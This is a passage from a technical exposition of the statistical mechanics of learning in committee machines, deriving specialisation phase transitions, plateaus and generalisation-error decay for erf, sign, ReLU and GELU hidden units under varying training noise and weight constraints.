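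What remains is to minimise

f = α̂Kε_g − s

over R, S and C, where f is −K times the free entropy. For erf units and K hidden units, the two ingredients are

ε_g = 1/3 + ((K−1)/π) [arcsin(C/2) − 2 arcsin(S/2)] − (2/π) arcsin(R/2),

s = ½ ln[1 + (K−1)C − (R + (K−1)S)²] + ((K−1)/2) ln[1 − C − (R−S)²].

As in the replica calculation, one logarithm corresponds to the sum of the student's weight vectors and the other to the K − 1 differences between units. Biehl and colleagues minimised this function in 1998, in the first analysis of a soft committee with finite K that learns from a fixed data set.

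### Two hidden units by hand

For K = 2 and small α̂, the minimum has R = S. Call the common value r. Setting the derivatives of f with respect to r and C to zero gives

2α̂/(π√(4−r²)) = r/(1 + C − 4r²),

4α̂/(π√(4−C²)) = 1/(1 + C − 4r²) − 1/(1 − C).

The quantity 1 + C − 4r² measures how much of the student's summed weight vector lies outside the space spanned by the teacher's vectors. It must shrink as α̂ grows, so the student learns the sum first. At r = 0.40, for example, the two equations give C = −0.12 and α̂ = 5.1, and the error has already fallen from 0.333 to 0.058.

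An unspecialised student cannot do much better than this. The lowest error possible with R = S is 0.011, at r = 0.52 and C = 0.07, and reaching it requires unlimited data. The error can fall further only if the two hidden units specialise, each aligning more closely with a different teacher unit.

To find out when they do, set R = r + d and S = r − d and expand f in d. Exchanging the two student units turns d into −d and leaves f unchanged, so there is no linear term, and to second order d doesn't mix with r or C. The coefficient of d² is

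2/(1 − C) − (4α̂/π) r/(4−r²)^(3/2).

The positive part is the entropy lost when the units become different, and the negative part is the gain in accuracy. While the sum is positive, R = S is a minimum. It reaches zero at

α̂_c = (π/2) (4−r²)^(3/2) / [r(1 − C)].

We now have three equations for r, C and α̂. Inserting α̂_c into the condition for r gives

r²(1 − C) = (4 − r²)(1 + C − 4r²),

and the condition for C then becomes

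r(4−r²)^(3/2) = (2 − r²)√(4−C²).

C turns out to be so small that we can replace the last square root by 2. The equation then contains only r, and trying a few values leads to r ≈ 0.483. The other equation is linear in C and gives

C = [r² − (4 − r²)(1 − 4r²)]/4 ≈ −0.003.

With these numbers, α̂_c is 23.7, the value Biehl and colleagues found numerically, and the error at the transition is 0.022. For N = 1000 and β = 0.1, the transition occurs at about 474,000 examples for 2000 weights.

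Beyond the transition, R and S differ and all three derivatives of f have to vanish separately. It is easiest to choose R and solve for the other quantities, including α̂:

| α̂ | R | S | C | ε_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.058 |
| 23.7 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.022 |
| 24.8 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.003 | 0.021 |
| 36.4 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.001 | 0.014 |
| 62.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −0.0004 | 0.008 |

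The overlaps separate quickly because their difference grows as a square root. With five per cent more data than at the critical point, R rises from 0.48 to 0.60 and S falls to 0.37. The error changes little at first. It has no jump at α̂_c, but it falls about twice as fast just above the transition as just below it.

### Why three or more units switch abruptly

For every K ≥ 3, Biehl and colleagues found a first-order transition instead. In *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser attribute the difference to a symmetry that only the K = 2 committee has. With two units, relabelling the student's units exchanges the diagonal overlaps with the off-diagonal ones, so f is the same for (R, S) and (S, R). A state with R < S is then a specialised state with the labels swapped. With three units, no relabelling can exchange the three diagonal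 overlaps with the six off-diagonal ones. A state with R < S is then a different kind of state, in which each student unit resembles every teacher unit except one.

The consequences follow from expanding f in the specialisation Δ = R − S, with R + (K−1)S held fixed. For general K the result is

f = f₀ + ((K−1)/2) [1/(1−C) − (2α̂/π) r/(4−r²)^(3/2)] Δ² − α̂ [(K−1)(K−2)/(3πK)] [(4+2r²)/(4−r²)^(5/2)] Δ³ + …

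The cubic term has a factor K − 2, so it vanishes for two units, as the symmetry requires. For three or more units, it lowers f on the side where R > S. This term can give f a second minimum at a positive Δ while the coefficient of Δ² is still positive and the unspecialised state is still stable. The second minimum becomes the deeper one before that coefficient reaches zero, so the typical student jumps to the specialised state without passing through small values of Δ.

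There are now three separate thresholds where K = 2 had one. Biehl and colleagues give the following values of α̂:

| K | Specialised state appears | Specialised state becomes optimal | Unspecialised state loses stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| K → ∞ | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

Two of the published values for K = 5 are slightly too high. Solving the same equations again confirms 44.3, but the two minima are equally deep at 45.9 rather than 46.6. The unspecialised state loses stability at 62.2 rather than 62.8, where the coefficient of Δ² vanishes. This condition has the same form as the formula for α̂_c above, with the values of r and C for five units. The published 62.8 is 4πK, where C changes sign in the unspecialised state. Neither correction changes the order of events.

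For five units, the specialised state first appears with R of about 0.55. When it becomes optimal, R jumps from 0.20 to about 0.65 and the error drops modestly, from 0.017 to 0.013. The error eventually falls to zero only on the specialised branch.

Oostwal and colleagues repeated the calculation two decades later and found a state that the first analysis had missed. When the solution with R = S stops being a minimum, a state with R < S replaces it. In the expansion, once the coefficient of Δ² is negative, the cubic term allows a shallow minimum at a small negative Δ. Its distance from zero grows in proportion to the excess over the threshold, as Oostwal and colleagues observed. The change from one state to the other is smooth, with no kink in the error. The new state remains a local minimum however much data the student receives, so a student with three or more units that starts on the wrong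 branch can stay on a poor solution even beyond the third threshold, where no unspecialised minimum exists any more.

All of this assumes that single values of R, S and C describe the student. Oostwal and colleagues tested the assumption by computing the full matrix of second derivatives with respect to all K² + K(K−1)/2 individual overlaps. The minima they report are stable against small deviations from the symmetric form. But other minima could still exist in which groups of units share a teacher unit, and the symmetric equations cannot describe those.

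### Very large committees

When K is large, learning takes place on two separate scales. The student learns the sum of the weight vectors from a number of examples proportional to N/β. On this scale, the natural variable is x = α̂K = βP/N. With S = Ŝ/K and C = Ĉ/K as before, Biehl and colleagues find a single, unspecialised solution:

Ŝ = x/(x + π), Ĉ = −πx/(x + π)².

The error is 1/3 + (Ĉ/2 − Ŝ)/π. At x = π, the student's overlap is half its final value and the error is 0.134. For large x, the error levels off at 1/3 − 1/π, or 0.015. When the error is plotted against α̂, this whole decline happens at α̂ = 0, so the learning curve starts on the plateau.

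Specialisation requires a number of examples proportional to NK/β. Its equation follows at once from the quenched equations of the large soft committee. As β goes to zero, D becomes 1 and q becomes R², which leaves R/(1 − R²) = α̂h(R)/π, or

α̂ = πR√(4−R²) / [(1 − R²)(2 − √(4−R²))].

The right-hand side has a minimum of 61.0 at R of about 0.6. As in the example with β = 10, specialised solutions exist only above this minimum. The specialised and unspecialised states have equal free energy at 69.1, where R jumps from zero to 0.76 and the error falls from 0.015 to 0.009.

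On this scale the unspecialised state never becomes unstable. A small amount of specialisation R lowers the error by only R³/(24π), because erf units are nearly linear, while the entropy per hidden unit falls by R²/2. However large α̂ is, the quadratic entropy loss outweighs the cubic reduction in error when R is small enough. This creates a free-energy barrier whose top lies near R = 8π/α̂. More data lowers the barrier and moves it towards R = 0, but does not remove it.

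The barrier disappears only because K is finite. An unspecialised student with K units has an overlap of about 1/K with each teacher vector, and around this value the gain from specialising does have a quadratic part. Inserting r = 1/K and C = 0 into the stability formula gives

α̂_d ≈ (π/2) · 8K = 4πK,

or P = 4πNK²/β. For K = 100, the unspecialised state is then locally stable up to α̂ of about 1257, which is 18 times the amount of data at which the specialised state becomes optimal. An algorithm that can only move downhill in free energy would need all of this data.

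### How the error falls once the units have specialised

For large α̂, the specialised student approaches the teacher and the equation above becomes simple. Near R = 1,

1 − R ≈ π√3 / [2(2 − √3)α̂].

The error in the large committee is 1/3 − [2 arcsin(R/2) + 1 − R]/π, and close to R = 1 this equals (1 − R)(2 − √3)/(π√3). In the product all the constants cancel except one:

ε_g = 1/(2α̂).

The preprint by Biehl and colleagues has 2/α̂ here, which is four times 1/(2α̂) and contradicts their own equation. The table for two units also supports 1/(2α̂). At α̂ = 62.9 the error is 0.0081, while 1/(2α̂) is 0.0079 and 2/α̂ is 0.032.

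The result does not depend on the details of erf units. Close to a perfect match, the loss is a quadratic function of the NK small deviations of the weights from the teacher's. In a Gibbs distribution, every such direction contributes 1/(2β) to the average loss, whatever its curvature. (This is the equipartition theorem, which also gives each vibration of a crystal the same average energy.) The total loss is Pε_g, so

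Pε_g = NK/(2β), and therefore ε_g = NK/(2βP) = 1/(2α̂).

Fixing the lengths of the K weight vectors removes only K of the NK directions, which makes no difference for large N. The argument holds for any K and any activation function for which the loss has an ordinary quadratic minimum. Afanah and Rosenow obtain the same law, 1/(2αβ), for ReLU units from their quenched equations and note that it agrees with the result for the erf committee.

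At this stage, the student's error is inversely proportional to β, so it comes from training noise in the weights and not from ambiguity in the data. Biehl and colleagues point out that plain gradient descent on a stream of fresh examples does much better, with an error that falls exponentially in P/(NK). The slow decay therefore comes from the noisy training and is a poor guide to how fast a good algorithm could learn the same rule.

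### How small β has to be

The results above strictly apply only as β goes to zero. For the large soft committee, the quenched equations show how quickly the approximation worsens as β grows. Apart from its effect through α̂, noise enters these equations mainly through the factor D = 1 + βV. On the scale P ∝ NK, the spread V between students' outputs is at most 0.015, so D is no more than 1.15 even at β = 10. The thresholds found earlier at that β, α = 7.1 and α = 8.0, correspond to αβ = 71 and 80, both about 16 per cent higher than the limiting values of 61.0 and 69.1. At β = 100, D can reach 2.5, and the limit no longer gives reliable numbers.

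Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby also compared the approximation with the exact replica theory of the perceptron, a network with a single unit. Its predictions of generalisation performance were very close to the exact results for rules that the student could represent exactly. For other rules, both the noisy limit and the annealed approximation generally gave the wrong shape of learning curve. The teacher and student here have matching architectures, which is the favourable case. Monte Carlo runs at β = 0.8 agree qualitatively with the transitions above.

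In the limit of very noisy training, q = R², so students that have no specific overlap with the teacher's units cannot have any with one another. They can when training is less noisy. Using the replica method, Ahr and colleagues found that at finite β the unspecialised branch has a further transition, beyond which q is positive while R stays at zero, as on the memorisation branch for g(x) = x².

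## What learning curves do committee machines have at low training temperature?

Lowering the training noise moves the soft committee's transition to much smaller training sets. For large K and any β, Ahr and colleagues find the same sequence as in the noisy limit. The network starts on an unspecialised plateau at ε_g = 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015, then makes a first-order jump to a specialised state, after which ε_g falls in proportion to 1/(αβ). The plateau's height does not depend on α or β, because ε_g depends only on R, which is zero there. On the specialised branch, less noise always lowers the error at a given α.

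Solving the two saddle-point equations for R and q numerically gives the following thresholds:

| β | Specialised state appears at α | Specialised state becomes optimal at α | ε_g just after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 0.0075 |
| 1000 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.003 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The high-temperature limit would put the transition at α = 69.1/β, which is 0.69 for β = 100. The real threshold cannot be that low, because the student needs at least one example per weight (α ≥ 1) at any temperature.

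Close to the teacher we can solve the equations by hand. The scatter between students' outputs is V = 1/[β(α − 1)], from the formula for 1 − q given earlier, and D = 1 + βV equals α/(α − 1). The other saddle-point equation then forces L, the error of the students' average output, to vanish to this order. So the average student is already right, and only the scatter of individual students around it remains:

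ε_g = V/2 = 1/[2β(α − 1)],  ε_t = V/(2D) = 1/(2αβ).

For large α, the training and generalisation errors agree and reduce to the noisy-limit result, 1/(2α̂). They differ greatly near α = 1. The generalisation error is twice the training error at α = 2 and eleven times the training error at α = 1.1.

### Why one example per weight is enough

As β goes to infinity at any fixed α above 1, the formula for ε_g goes to zero. The replica-symmetric theory therefore predicts a jump from the plateau straight to perfect generalisation at α = 1, where the number of equations equals the number of unknowns. A noise-free label from a soft committee is a real number, so a student that fits all the data satisfies P equations, σ(x_μ) = τ(x_μ), in NK unknown weights.

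With fewer examples (P) than weights (NK), the students with zero training error form a surface of dimension NK − P. The teacher lies on this surface, but so do far more unspecialised students, and a typical student on it still has a generalisation error of 0.015. At P = NK the surface shrinks to isolated points, and any further example excludes all of them except the teacher and its copies with relabelled hidden units.

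The same count appears in the free entropy. Around the teacher, the Gibbs distribution has a width proportional to 1/√β in each of NK directions, which gives a volume of order β^(−NK/2). On the unspecialised branch, each of the P equations confines the student to a layer of thickness 1/√β, which gives β^(−P/2). Per weight, the leading terms are

Φ_specialised ≈ −½ ln β and Φ_unspecialised ≈ −(α/2) ln β,

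so the specialised state wins as soon as α exceeds 1. Above α = 1, the unspecialised volume is smaller than the neighbourhood of even one exact solution. Students in that state therefore cannot really fit all the data, although the replica-symmetric solution with q = 0 formally gives them zero training error. The theory is less reliable on that branch than on the specialised one, where the count of equations supports it independently.

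The argument requires smooth, nonlinear hidden units, because a linear committee's output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors. It also does not provide a way to find the teacher. Ahr and colleagues find that the unspecialised state stays locally stable at every α, and some of their gradient-descent runs settled in that state while others settled in a specialised one.

### A second transition on the plateau

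The unspecialised branch has a further transition, where q becomes positive while R stays at zero. This changes the training error but not the generalisation error. Before the transition, q is also zero, so V, L and D do not depend on α, and neither does the training error. For β = 100, the training error in this regime is 0.0042, well below the generalisation error of 0.015. Each student fits some accidental features of the examples, and different students do so in unrelated ways.

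To find where this ends, set R = 0, which satisfies the first saddle-point equation. The second becomes

α = πqD²/[β²(1 − q)² L h(q)].

The right-hand side is large for q near 0 and near 1 and has a minimum in between. At β = 100 the minimum is α ≈ 6.18, at q ≈ 0.45, which is where Ahr and colleagues locate the transition. They report α ≈ 139 for β = 10 and α ≈ 489 for β = 5, so even with moderate noise the transition requires a much larger training set.

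When q jumps at the transition, the training error rises slightly, to 0.0043 for β = 100. It continues to rise with α because students are less able to fit chance patterns as the number of examples grows. As α goes to infinity, q approaches 1, meaning that all students settle on the same wrong weights, and the training error too reaches 0.015.

Ahr and colleagues warn that the replica-symmetric account of this transition may be incomplete. In committees of sign units, replica symmetry breaking moves the corresponding transition to a smaller α and makes it continuous.

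### Sign units with separate inputs

The hard committees in this section also take the sign of their units' summed votes, and this sign is the label. The training loss is the number of misclassified examples, and ε_g is the probability of misclassifying a fresh input. A correct label now constrains the student's weights only through an inequality. Unless one of the teacher's weighted sums is exactly zero, a small enough change to its weights leaves all P labels unchanged. With continuous weights, the teacher therefore lies inside a region of students with zero training error that has positive volume at any finite P. A typical student in this region differs from the teacher, so ε_g cannot reach zero at finite α.

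Schwarze and Hertz, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, first solved a version in which the hidden units share no inputs. Each unit sees N/K of the N input components, so the network has N weights in total and α is P/N. With many hidden units, the replica calculation has almost the same form as for a single unit. The data term only needs (2/π) arcsin q and (2/π) arcsin R in place of q and R, and the error is

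ε_g = (1/π) arccos[(2/π) arcsin R].

For continuous weights they find a smooth learning curve with no transition at any α or β. Separate inputs remove the permutation symmetry, so each student unit can match only the teacher unit that sees the same inputs. The correlation between the outputs grows in proportion to R from the start, and the student has no unspecialised state to get stuck in.

Without training noise, the error at large α is 1.25/α, twice that of a single unit. A rough calculation explains the factor of two. Suppose that the error near the teacher behaves as (1 − R)^s. The logarithm of the volume of weight space per weight is ½ ln(1 − R), which equals (1/2s) ln ε_g up to a constant. In the annealed approximation, the data contribute α ln(1 − ε_g), or about −αε_g. The sum of the two terms is largest at

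ε_g = 1/(2sα).

The error of a single sign unit is proportional to the angle between student and teacher, so s = 1/2 and ε_g = 1/α. In a large committee, the student's vote before the final sign differs from the teacher's by a relative amount of order √(1 − R). The error after the final sign scales as the square root of this difference, so s = 1/4 and ε_g = 2/α. The replica calculation lowers both prefactors by the same factor, to about 62 per cent of these values.

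In the soft committee the error is proportional to 1 − R, so s = 1. The difference in s comes from the arcsine. For sign units its argument is q, and the slope of arcsin q is infinite at q = 1. For erf units the argument is q/2, which never exceeds one half, so the slope stays finite. Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, identifies the singular slope as the essential difference between a large hard committee and a single unit.

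Monasson and Zecchina (1995), in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, confirmed the decay by a different route. They split the region of correct students according to the outputs of the hidden units on each training example, and obtained ε_g = 2Γ/α with

1/Γ = −√π ∫ H(u) ln H(u) du,

where H(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u. Evaluating the integral gives 2Γ = 1.25. They also found that the curve passes smoothly through the network's storage capacity, about (16/π)√(ln K) examples per weight, beyond which no student could fit random labels. Labels that follow a rule are a tiny fraction of all possible labellings, so the limit for random ones leaves no trace in the learning curve.

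The 1.25/α law assumes a committee large enough for the sum of its votes to be Gaussian. By Urbanczik's criterion, K[1 − (2/π) arcsin q] must be large. With the values of q from Monasson and Zecchina, 1 − (2/π) arcsin q is about 7.7/α², so the law applies as long as α is well below √K.

### Why binary weights can reach zero error

If every weight is either +1 or −1, the student has only finitely many options. The examples can then eliminate every wrong one, which is impossible when the weights are continuous. For the committee with separate inputs and no training noise, we can estimate when this happens. The number of students with overlap R is exp[N s(R)], with

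s(R) = −½(1 + R) ln[½(1 + R)] − ½(1 − R) ln[½(1 − R)].

A student with error ε_g labels all P examples correctly with probability (1 − ε_g)^P. The average number of students with overlap R that survive is therefore

exp{N[s(R) + α ln(1 − ε_g(R))]}.

Once α exceeds about 1.14, the exponent is negative for every R below 1, so a typical data set leaves no wrong student with zero training error. The teacher has N binary weights and each example supplies at most one bit, so P must be at least N to identify the teacher. Without noise, the transition to perfect generalisation must therefore lie between α = 1 and about α = 1.14.

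Students with a small fraction δ of their weights wrong have an error of order δ^(1/4). The logarithm of the number of such students, divided by the number of weights, is of order δ ln(1/δ), which is far smaller. The examples therefore eliminate these students along with the rest, and R jumps to exactly 1, a transition that physicists compare to freezing.

At β = 1, Schwarze and Hertz find that the perfect state becomes optimal at α = 1.98. The state with R < 1 remains metastable up to α = 3.56, and in their simulations the student followed different curves depending on whether they added or removed examples. The same sequence occurs at every temperature. At low temperatures, however, the replica-symmetric entropy of the metastable state is negative. Entropy that counts discrete students cannot be negative, so replica symmetry must break there.

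The soft committee and the binary hard committee thus both reach zero error near one example per weight, but for different reasons. In the soft committee, each real-valued label gives an equation that the continuous weights must satisfy, so about as many examples as weights are enough to determine them. The binary hard committee has a finite number of possible weight vectors, so binary labels are enough to identify the correct one.

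### Sign units that share all inputs

When every hidden unit sees the whole input, the permutation symmetry and the plateau both return. Schwarze and Hertz first treated this case in the annealed approximation. With continuous weights and many hidden units, the error levels off at 0.206, drops abruptly when the units specialise, and then falls as 1/α. With binary weights, the student begins on the same plateau but then freezes into a perfect copy of the teacher.

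Schwarze and Hertz, in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, then replaced the annealed approximation with a replica calculation. They again found first-order transitions for both kinds of weights and perfect alignment for binary ones, but the positions of the transitions changed considerably. The error on the plateau also depends on the temperature, which the annealed theory had missed. Unexpectedly, more training noise lowers this error.

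The similarity between the student's own units explains this. Urbanczik points out that if the hidden units of a very large committee share a common component of fixed size, the committee behaves like a single unit that points along this component. In the annealed solution, the common component shrinks as K grows, but slowly enough to dominate the vote. The best single unit points along the sum of the teacher's vectors. Its weighted sum has a correlation of √(2/π) with the teacher's vote, which gives an error of (1/π) arccos √(2/π) = 0.206.

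Without noise, the student's units are on average as dissimilar as the teacher's. The correlation between the two networks' votes is then 2/π, and the error is (1/π) arccos(2/π) = 0.280. In a soft committee, by contrast, the squared loss fixes the size of the output, so the plateau has a fixed height.

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, solved the noise-free case again and proved the replica formula under a technical assumption. For Gaussian weights and large K, they find that the error plateaus at 0.28. The specialised state appears at α = 7.17 and becomes optimal at α = 7.65, after which the error jumps down and eventually decays as 1.25/α. Their α is the number of examples per input, so it is K times larger than the α used here. These results confirm the picture from Schwarze and Hertz's replica calculation and show that the annealed plateau of 0.206 is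 too low without noise.

The decay matches that of the committee with separate inputs because the shared inputs cease to matter near the teacher. On the scale P ∝ NK, the summed weight vector is already correct, and the error is

ε_g = (1/π) arccos[(2/π)(1 − R + arcsin R)].

Near R = 1, the arcsine is steep and dominates the linear term, so the formula reduces to the one for separate inputs. Near R = 0, the linear parts cancel, and specialisation improves the correlation only at order R³. The unspecialised state is therefore locally stable, for the same reason as in the soft committee.

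For two hidden units with Gaussian weights, Aubin and colleagues find a continuous transition at α = 1.02, consistent with the exchange symmetry that makes the soft committee's transition continuous at K = 2. For binary weights, the optimal student jumps to zero error at α = 0.77. This is below one example per weight because a tied vote counts as a third label, so an example can provide up to 1.5 bits. Their message-passing algorithm, which estimates the weights iteratively, specialises at α = 0.79 but reaches zero error only near α = 1.00.

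### Hard and soft committees side by side

For large K, the cases compare as follows. "Separate" means that the hidden units share no inputs, and "full" means that each unit receives every input.

| Unit | Weights | Connectivity | Order of transition | Error at large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | continuous | full | first | 1/(2αβ); zero for α > 1 at β = ∞ |
| sign | continuous | separate | none | 1.25/α at β = ∞ |
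| sign | continuous | full | first | 1.25/α at β = ∞ |
| sign | binary | separate | first | zero after the transition |
| sign | binary | full | first | zero after the transition |

Training noise causes all the error of a specialised soft committee. In a hard committee with continuous weights, most of the error arises because the labels determine the weights only to within a small region. Lowering the training temperature to zero in the hard committee therefore changes the prefactor of the error's 1/α decay but not the power.

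Specialisation also takes more examples when the labels are sharp. A noise-free soft committee specialises at one example per weight, and a hard one with full connectivity at 7.65. At that point the fully connected hard committee still has an error of 0.28, compared with roughly 0.16 for a hard committee with separate inputs, which has no symmetry to break.

All the fully connected committees in the table have a metastable unspecialised state. Schwarze and Hertz find that it persists for arbitrarily large α and that a stochastic training algorithm takes a time exponential in the system size to escape it. This holds when K goes to infinity first. For a large but finite hard committee, Aubin and colleagues conclude that their message-passing algorithm stays in the unspecialised state unless P grows at least as fast as NK², the same scaling as in the very noisy soft committee.

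## How do the activation function and weight decay change the learning curve?

The erf and sign units of the previous sections are odd functions, so changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), is not odd. Oostwal and colleagues compared soft committees of erf and ReLU units in the limit of very noisy training, using fixed-length weight vectors. With three or more erf units, the student jumps to the specialised state. With ReLU units, they found that R and S separate gradually for every K, starting at a critical α̂ of about 6.1 for two hidden units and 2π for very many. With very many ReLU units, the error falls almost at once from 0.341 to a plateau at 0.091 and stays there until the transition.

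### Attraction between hidden units

If we expand the squared error, every pair of hidden units contributes an average product k(ρ) = ⟨g(u)g(v)⟩, where ρ is the overlap of their weight vectors. Student–teacher pairs enter with a minus sign and student–student pairs with a plus sign. Training therefore pulls student units towards teacher units and pushes student units away from each other. The strength of both forces depends on the activation function:

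erf: k(ρ) = ρ/π + ρ³/(24π) + …

ReLU: k(ρ) = 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

The constant terms cancel. The linear terms depend only on the sums of the weight vectors, which the student matches early. Whether individual units specialise depends on the remaining terms. For large K and small R, the free energy per hidden unit is

f/K = constant + ½R² + ¼R⁴ − α̂[k(R) − k(0) − k′(0)R] + …

The first two powers of R represent the entropy that a student unit loses by aligning with one teacher unit. For erf units, the attraction starts at R³, so the quadratic entropy loss creates the barrier described earlier. For ReLU units, the attraction is also quadratic, and the coefficient of R² is ½ − α̂/(4π). This coefficient reaches zero at α̂ = 2π, and the barrier never forms. Just beyond that point, the positive R⁴ term keeps R small.

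Setting the full derivative to zero gives the whole curve:

α̂ = 2πR/[(1 − R²) arcsin R].

| α̂ | R | ε_g |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 6.8 | 0.3 | 0.084 |
| 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 15.1 | 0.8 | 0.036 |
| 26.6 | 0.9 | 0.020 |

The thresholds of 2π for ReLU and 69.1 for erf are not directly comparable, because multiplying an activation function by a constant only rescales α̂, as Oostwal and colleagues point out. If we rescale the erf units until both plateaus have the same height, the erf transition moves from 69.1 to about 11.4, which is still later than 2π, but by much less.

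The formula for α̂ doesn't change when R becomes −R, so a second solution exists in which each student vector points away from its teacher vector. For large K, this anti-specialised state has exactly the same error as the specialised one. Because max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x), a reversed ReLU unit differs from the original only by a linear function, which the other student units can together supply through small overlaps with the same teacher unit. In smaller committees, they supply it imperfectly, so the anti-specialised error is slightly higher. With erf units, the others can't make up the difference, so the error of an anti-specialised student remains high.

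The ReLU transition is strictly continuous only for K = 2 and in the limit K → ∞. For other K, the unspecialised overlap is about 1/K rather than zero, and expanding k around it produces a small cubic term like the one that makes the erf transition abrupt. For K = 10, the expansion gives a jump in R − S of about 0.03, which is hard to notice on a learning curve. Oostwal and colleagues minimised the free energy numerically and report a continuous transition for every K.

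The overlap C between the student's own units also has a different sign in the two cases. If c₁ and c₂ are the coefficients of ρ and ρ² in k, the unspecialised state of a large committee has

C ≈ (4c₂ − 1/α̂)/(c₁K²).

For erf units, c₂ is zero and C is negative. For ReLU units, C turns positive at α̂ = π, halfway to the transition. Oostwal and colleagues found that it peaks at the transition and then declines towards zero. But C is only of order 1/K², so it has little influence on the transition. The quadratic attraction between student and teacher units determines whether there is a gradual change or a jump.

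### Other activation functions

The same argument works for any reasonable activation function if we expand it in Hermite polynomials, g(x) = Σ a_n He_n(x). The first four are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. For two standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the average of He_n(u)He_m(v) is n!ρⁿ if n = m and zero otherwise, an identity that *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) derives from Mehler's formula. The average product of two hidden units is therefore a power series:

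k(ρ) = Σ c_n ρⁿ, with c_n = n! a_n².

The coefficients cannot be negative. For a large committee in the noisy limit, they determine the main features of the learning curve. The plateau has height c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + …, which is the variance of the nonlinear part of a hidden unit's output. The unspecialised state loses stability at α̂ = 1/(2c₂). A continuous transition requires c₃ = 0 and c₄ < c₂/2. If c₃ is small but nonzero, R jumps by about c₃/(c₂ − 2c₄).

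Richert, Straat and colleagues (2023), in *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis*, studied a case that separates two possible explanations. ReLU is convex and erf is not, so convexity might have been the reason for the smooth transition. The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU),

g(x) = (x/2)[1 + erf(γx/√2)],

looks like a rounded ReLU but dips below zero for negative inputs, so it isn't convex. They found a continuous transition for every slope γ, which rules out convexity as a requirement. In terms of the Hermite coefficients, the odd part of GELU is exactly x/2, so c₃ vanishes. Its c₂ gives

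α̂_c = 2π(1 + γ²)³/[γ²(2 + γ²)²].

α̂_c is 5.58 at γ = 1, as Richert and colleagues report, and its minimum is 5.30 at γ = √2. As γ grows, GELU approaches ReLU and α̂_c approaches 2π, its value for ReLU. As γ goes to zero, the unit becomes linear and α̂_c diverges.

Richert and colleagues then mixed GELU with erf in the proportions 1 − δ and δ, and proved for large K that any δ above zero makes the transition discontinuous. The erf part adds a cubic coefficient c₃ proportional to δ². For small δ, however, the jump is tiny. The formula above gives about 0.002 for γ = 1 and 10 per cent erf, and a jump of this size is unlikely to trap a training run. With 75 per cent erf, the jump is obvious even for three hidden units.

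Hermite expansions also make it practical to compute learning curves when no closed formula for k exists. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2024), in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*, used them for students that see each example once. With two hidden units, ten terms of the series were enough to closely match the exact equations. The approximation error was largest for ReLU, because its sharp corner requires high-order polynomials. The method also allows the student and teacher to have different activation functions. With a ReLU teacher, students with similar activation functions learned the rule with a small error, while an erf student's error levelled off at a higher value.

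Citton, Richert and Biehl extended the expansion to the equilibrium theory in *Phase transition analysis for shallow neural networks with arbitrary activation functions* (2025). Pérez Ortiz and colleagues describe that analysis as an annealed calculation for very large data sets. The analysis therefore shares the main weakness of the noisy limit, the lack of a separate variable for the overlap between two students trained on the same data.

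### ReLU units at low training noise

If we took the noisy limit literally, a ReLU committee would specialise at α = 2π/β, which goes to zero as the noise disappears. Afanah and Rosenow replaced it with a replica calculation for weight vectors of fixed length. As in the erf case, the spread V between students' outputs weakens the effect of the data by a factor D = 1 + βV. On the ReLU plateau, V is ¼ − 1/(2π), so the condition αβ/D = 2π becomes

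α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

At β = 10 the critical α, α_c, is 1.20, about twice the estimate from the noisy limit. As β goes to infinity, α_c approaches 0.57. Afanah and Rosenow find that specialisation sets in continuously at every β, with R growing as the square root of α − α_c.

Their equations simplify further in the noise-free limit. At β = ∞, the Gibbs distribution is uniform over all students that fit the data. If the student's vectors have the correct length, this is the Bayes-optimal case, so q = R and a single equation remains:

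α = R[π/2 − √(1 − R²) − R arcsin R]/[(1 − R) arcsin R].

For a ReLU committee, R rises from zero at α = 0.57 to 0.83 at α = 1, where the error of a sampled student is 0.032. At α = 1, the perfect solution R = 1 becomes optimal, by the same count of equations and unknown weights as for erf units. The noise-free learning curve therefore has a kink at α = 0.57 and drops abruptly to zero at α = 1. An erf committee stays on its plateau until α = 1, where its error also drops abruptly to zero. The ReLU student improves earlier because of the quadratic attraction.

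### Students that agree with each other but not with the teacher

Real training rarely fixes the length of the weight vectors. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues use weight decay instead. In the Gibbs distribution, the penalty (λ/2)|W|² acts as a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(βλ) for each weight. The teacher's weights have variance one, so the prior is correct when βλ = 1.

Their example with g(x) = x², β = 10 and λ = 0.1 satisfies this condition. On the memorising branch, where q_d is positive but m_d is zero, different students have the same weights, but they fit accidental features of the data set rather than the rule. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues chose the name "memorising" by analogy with the storage problem, where the labels are random and there is no rule to learn.

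The quadratic function separates the branches clearly, but it makes the network's output depend only on Σ_j (w_j·x)², which stays the same when we rotate the student's K weight vectors into one another. The specialised branch therefore represents a continuous family of equivalent students. With ReLU or erf units, by contrast, students are equivalent only if they differ by a relabelling of the hidden units.

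Memorising becomes important when training noise is low. For ReLU units of fixed length, setting R = 0 in the replica equations gives the point at which students begin to resemble one another without resembling the teacher:

α_m = α_c[1 + 1/(βV)].

At β = 10 this is 2.5, well after the student has specialised. As β grows, the two thresholds approach each other, and at β = ∞ both are 0.57.

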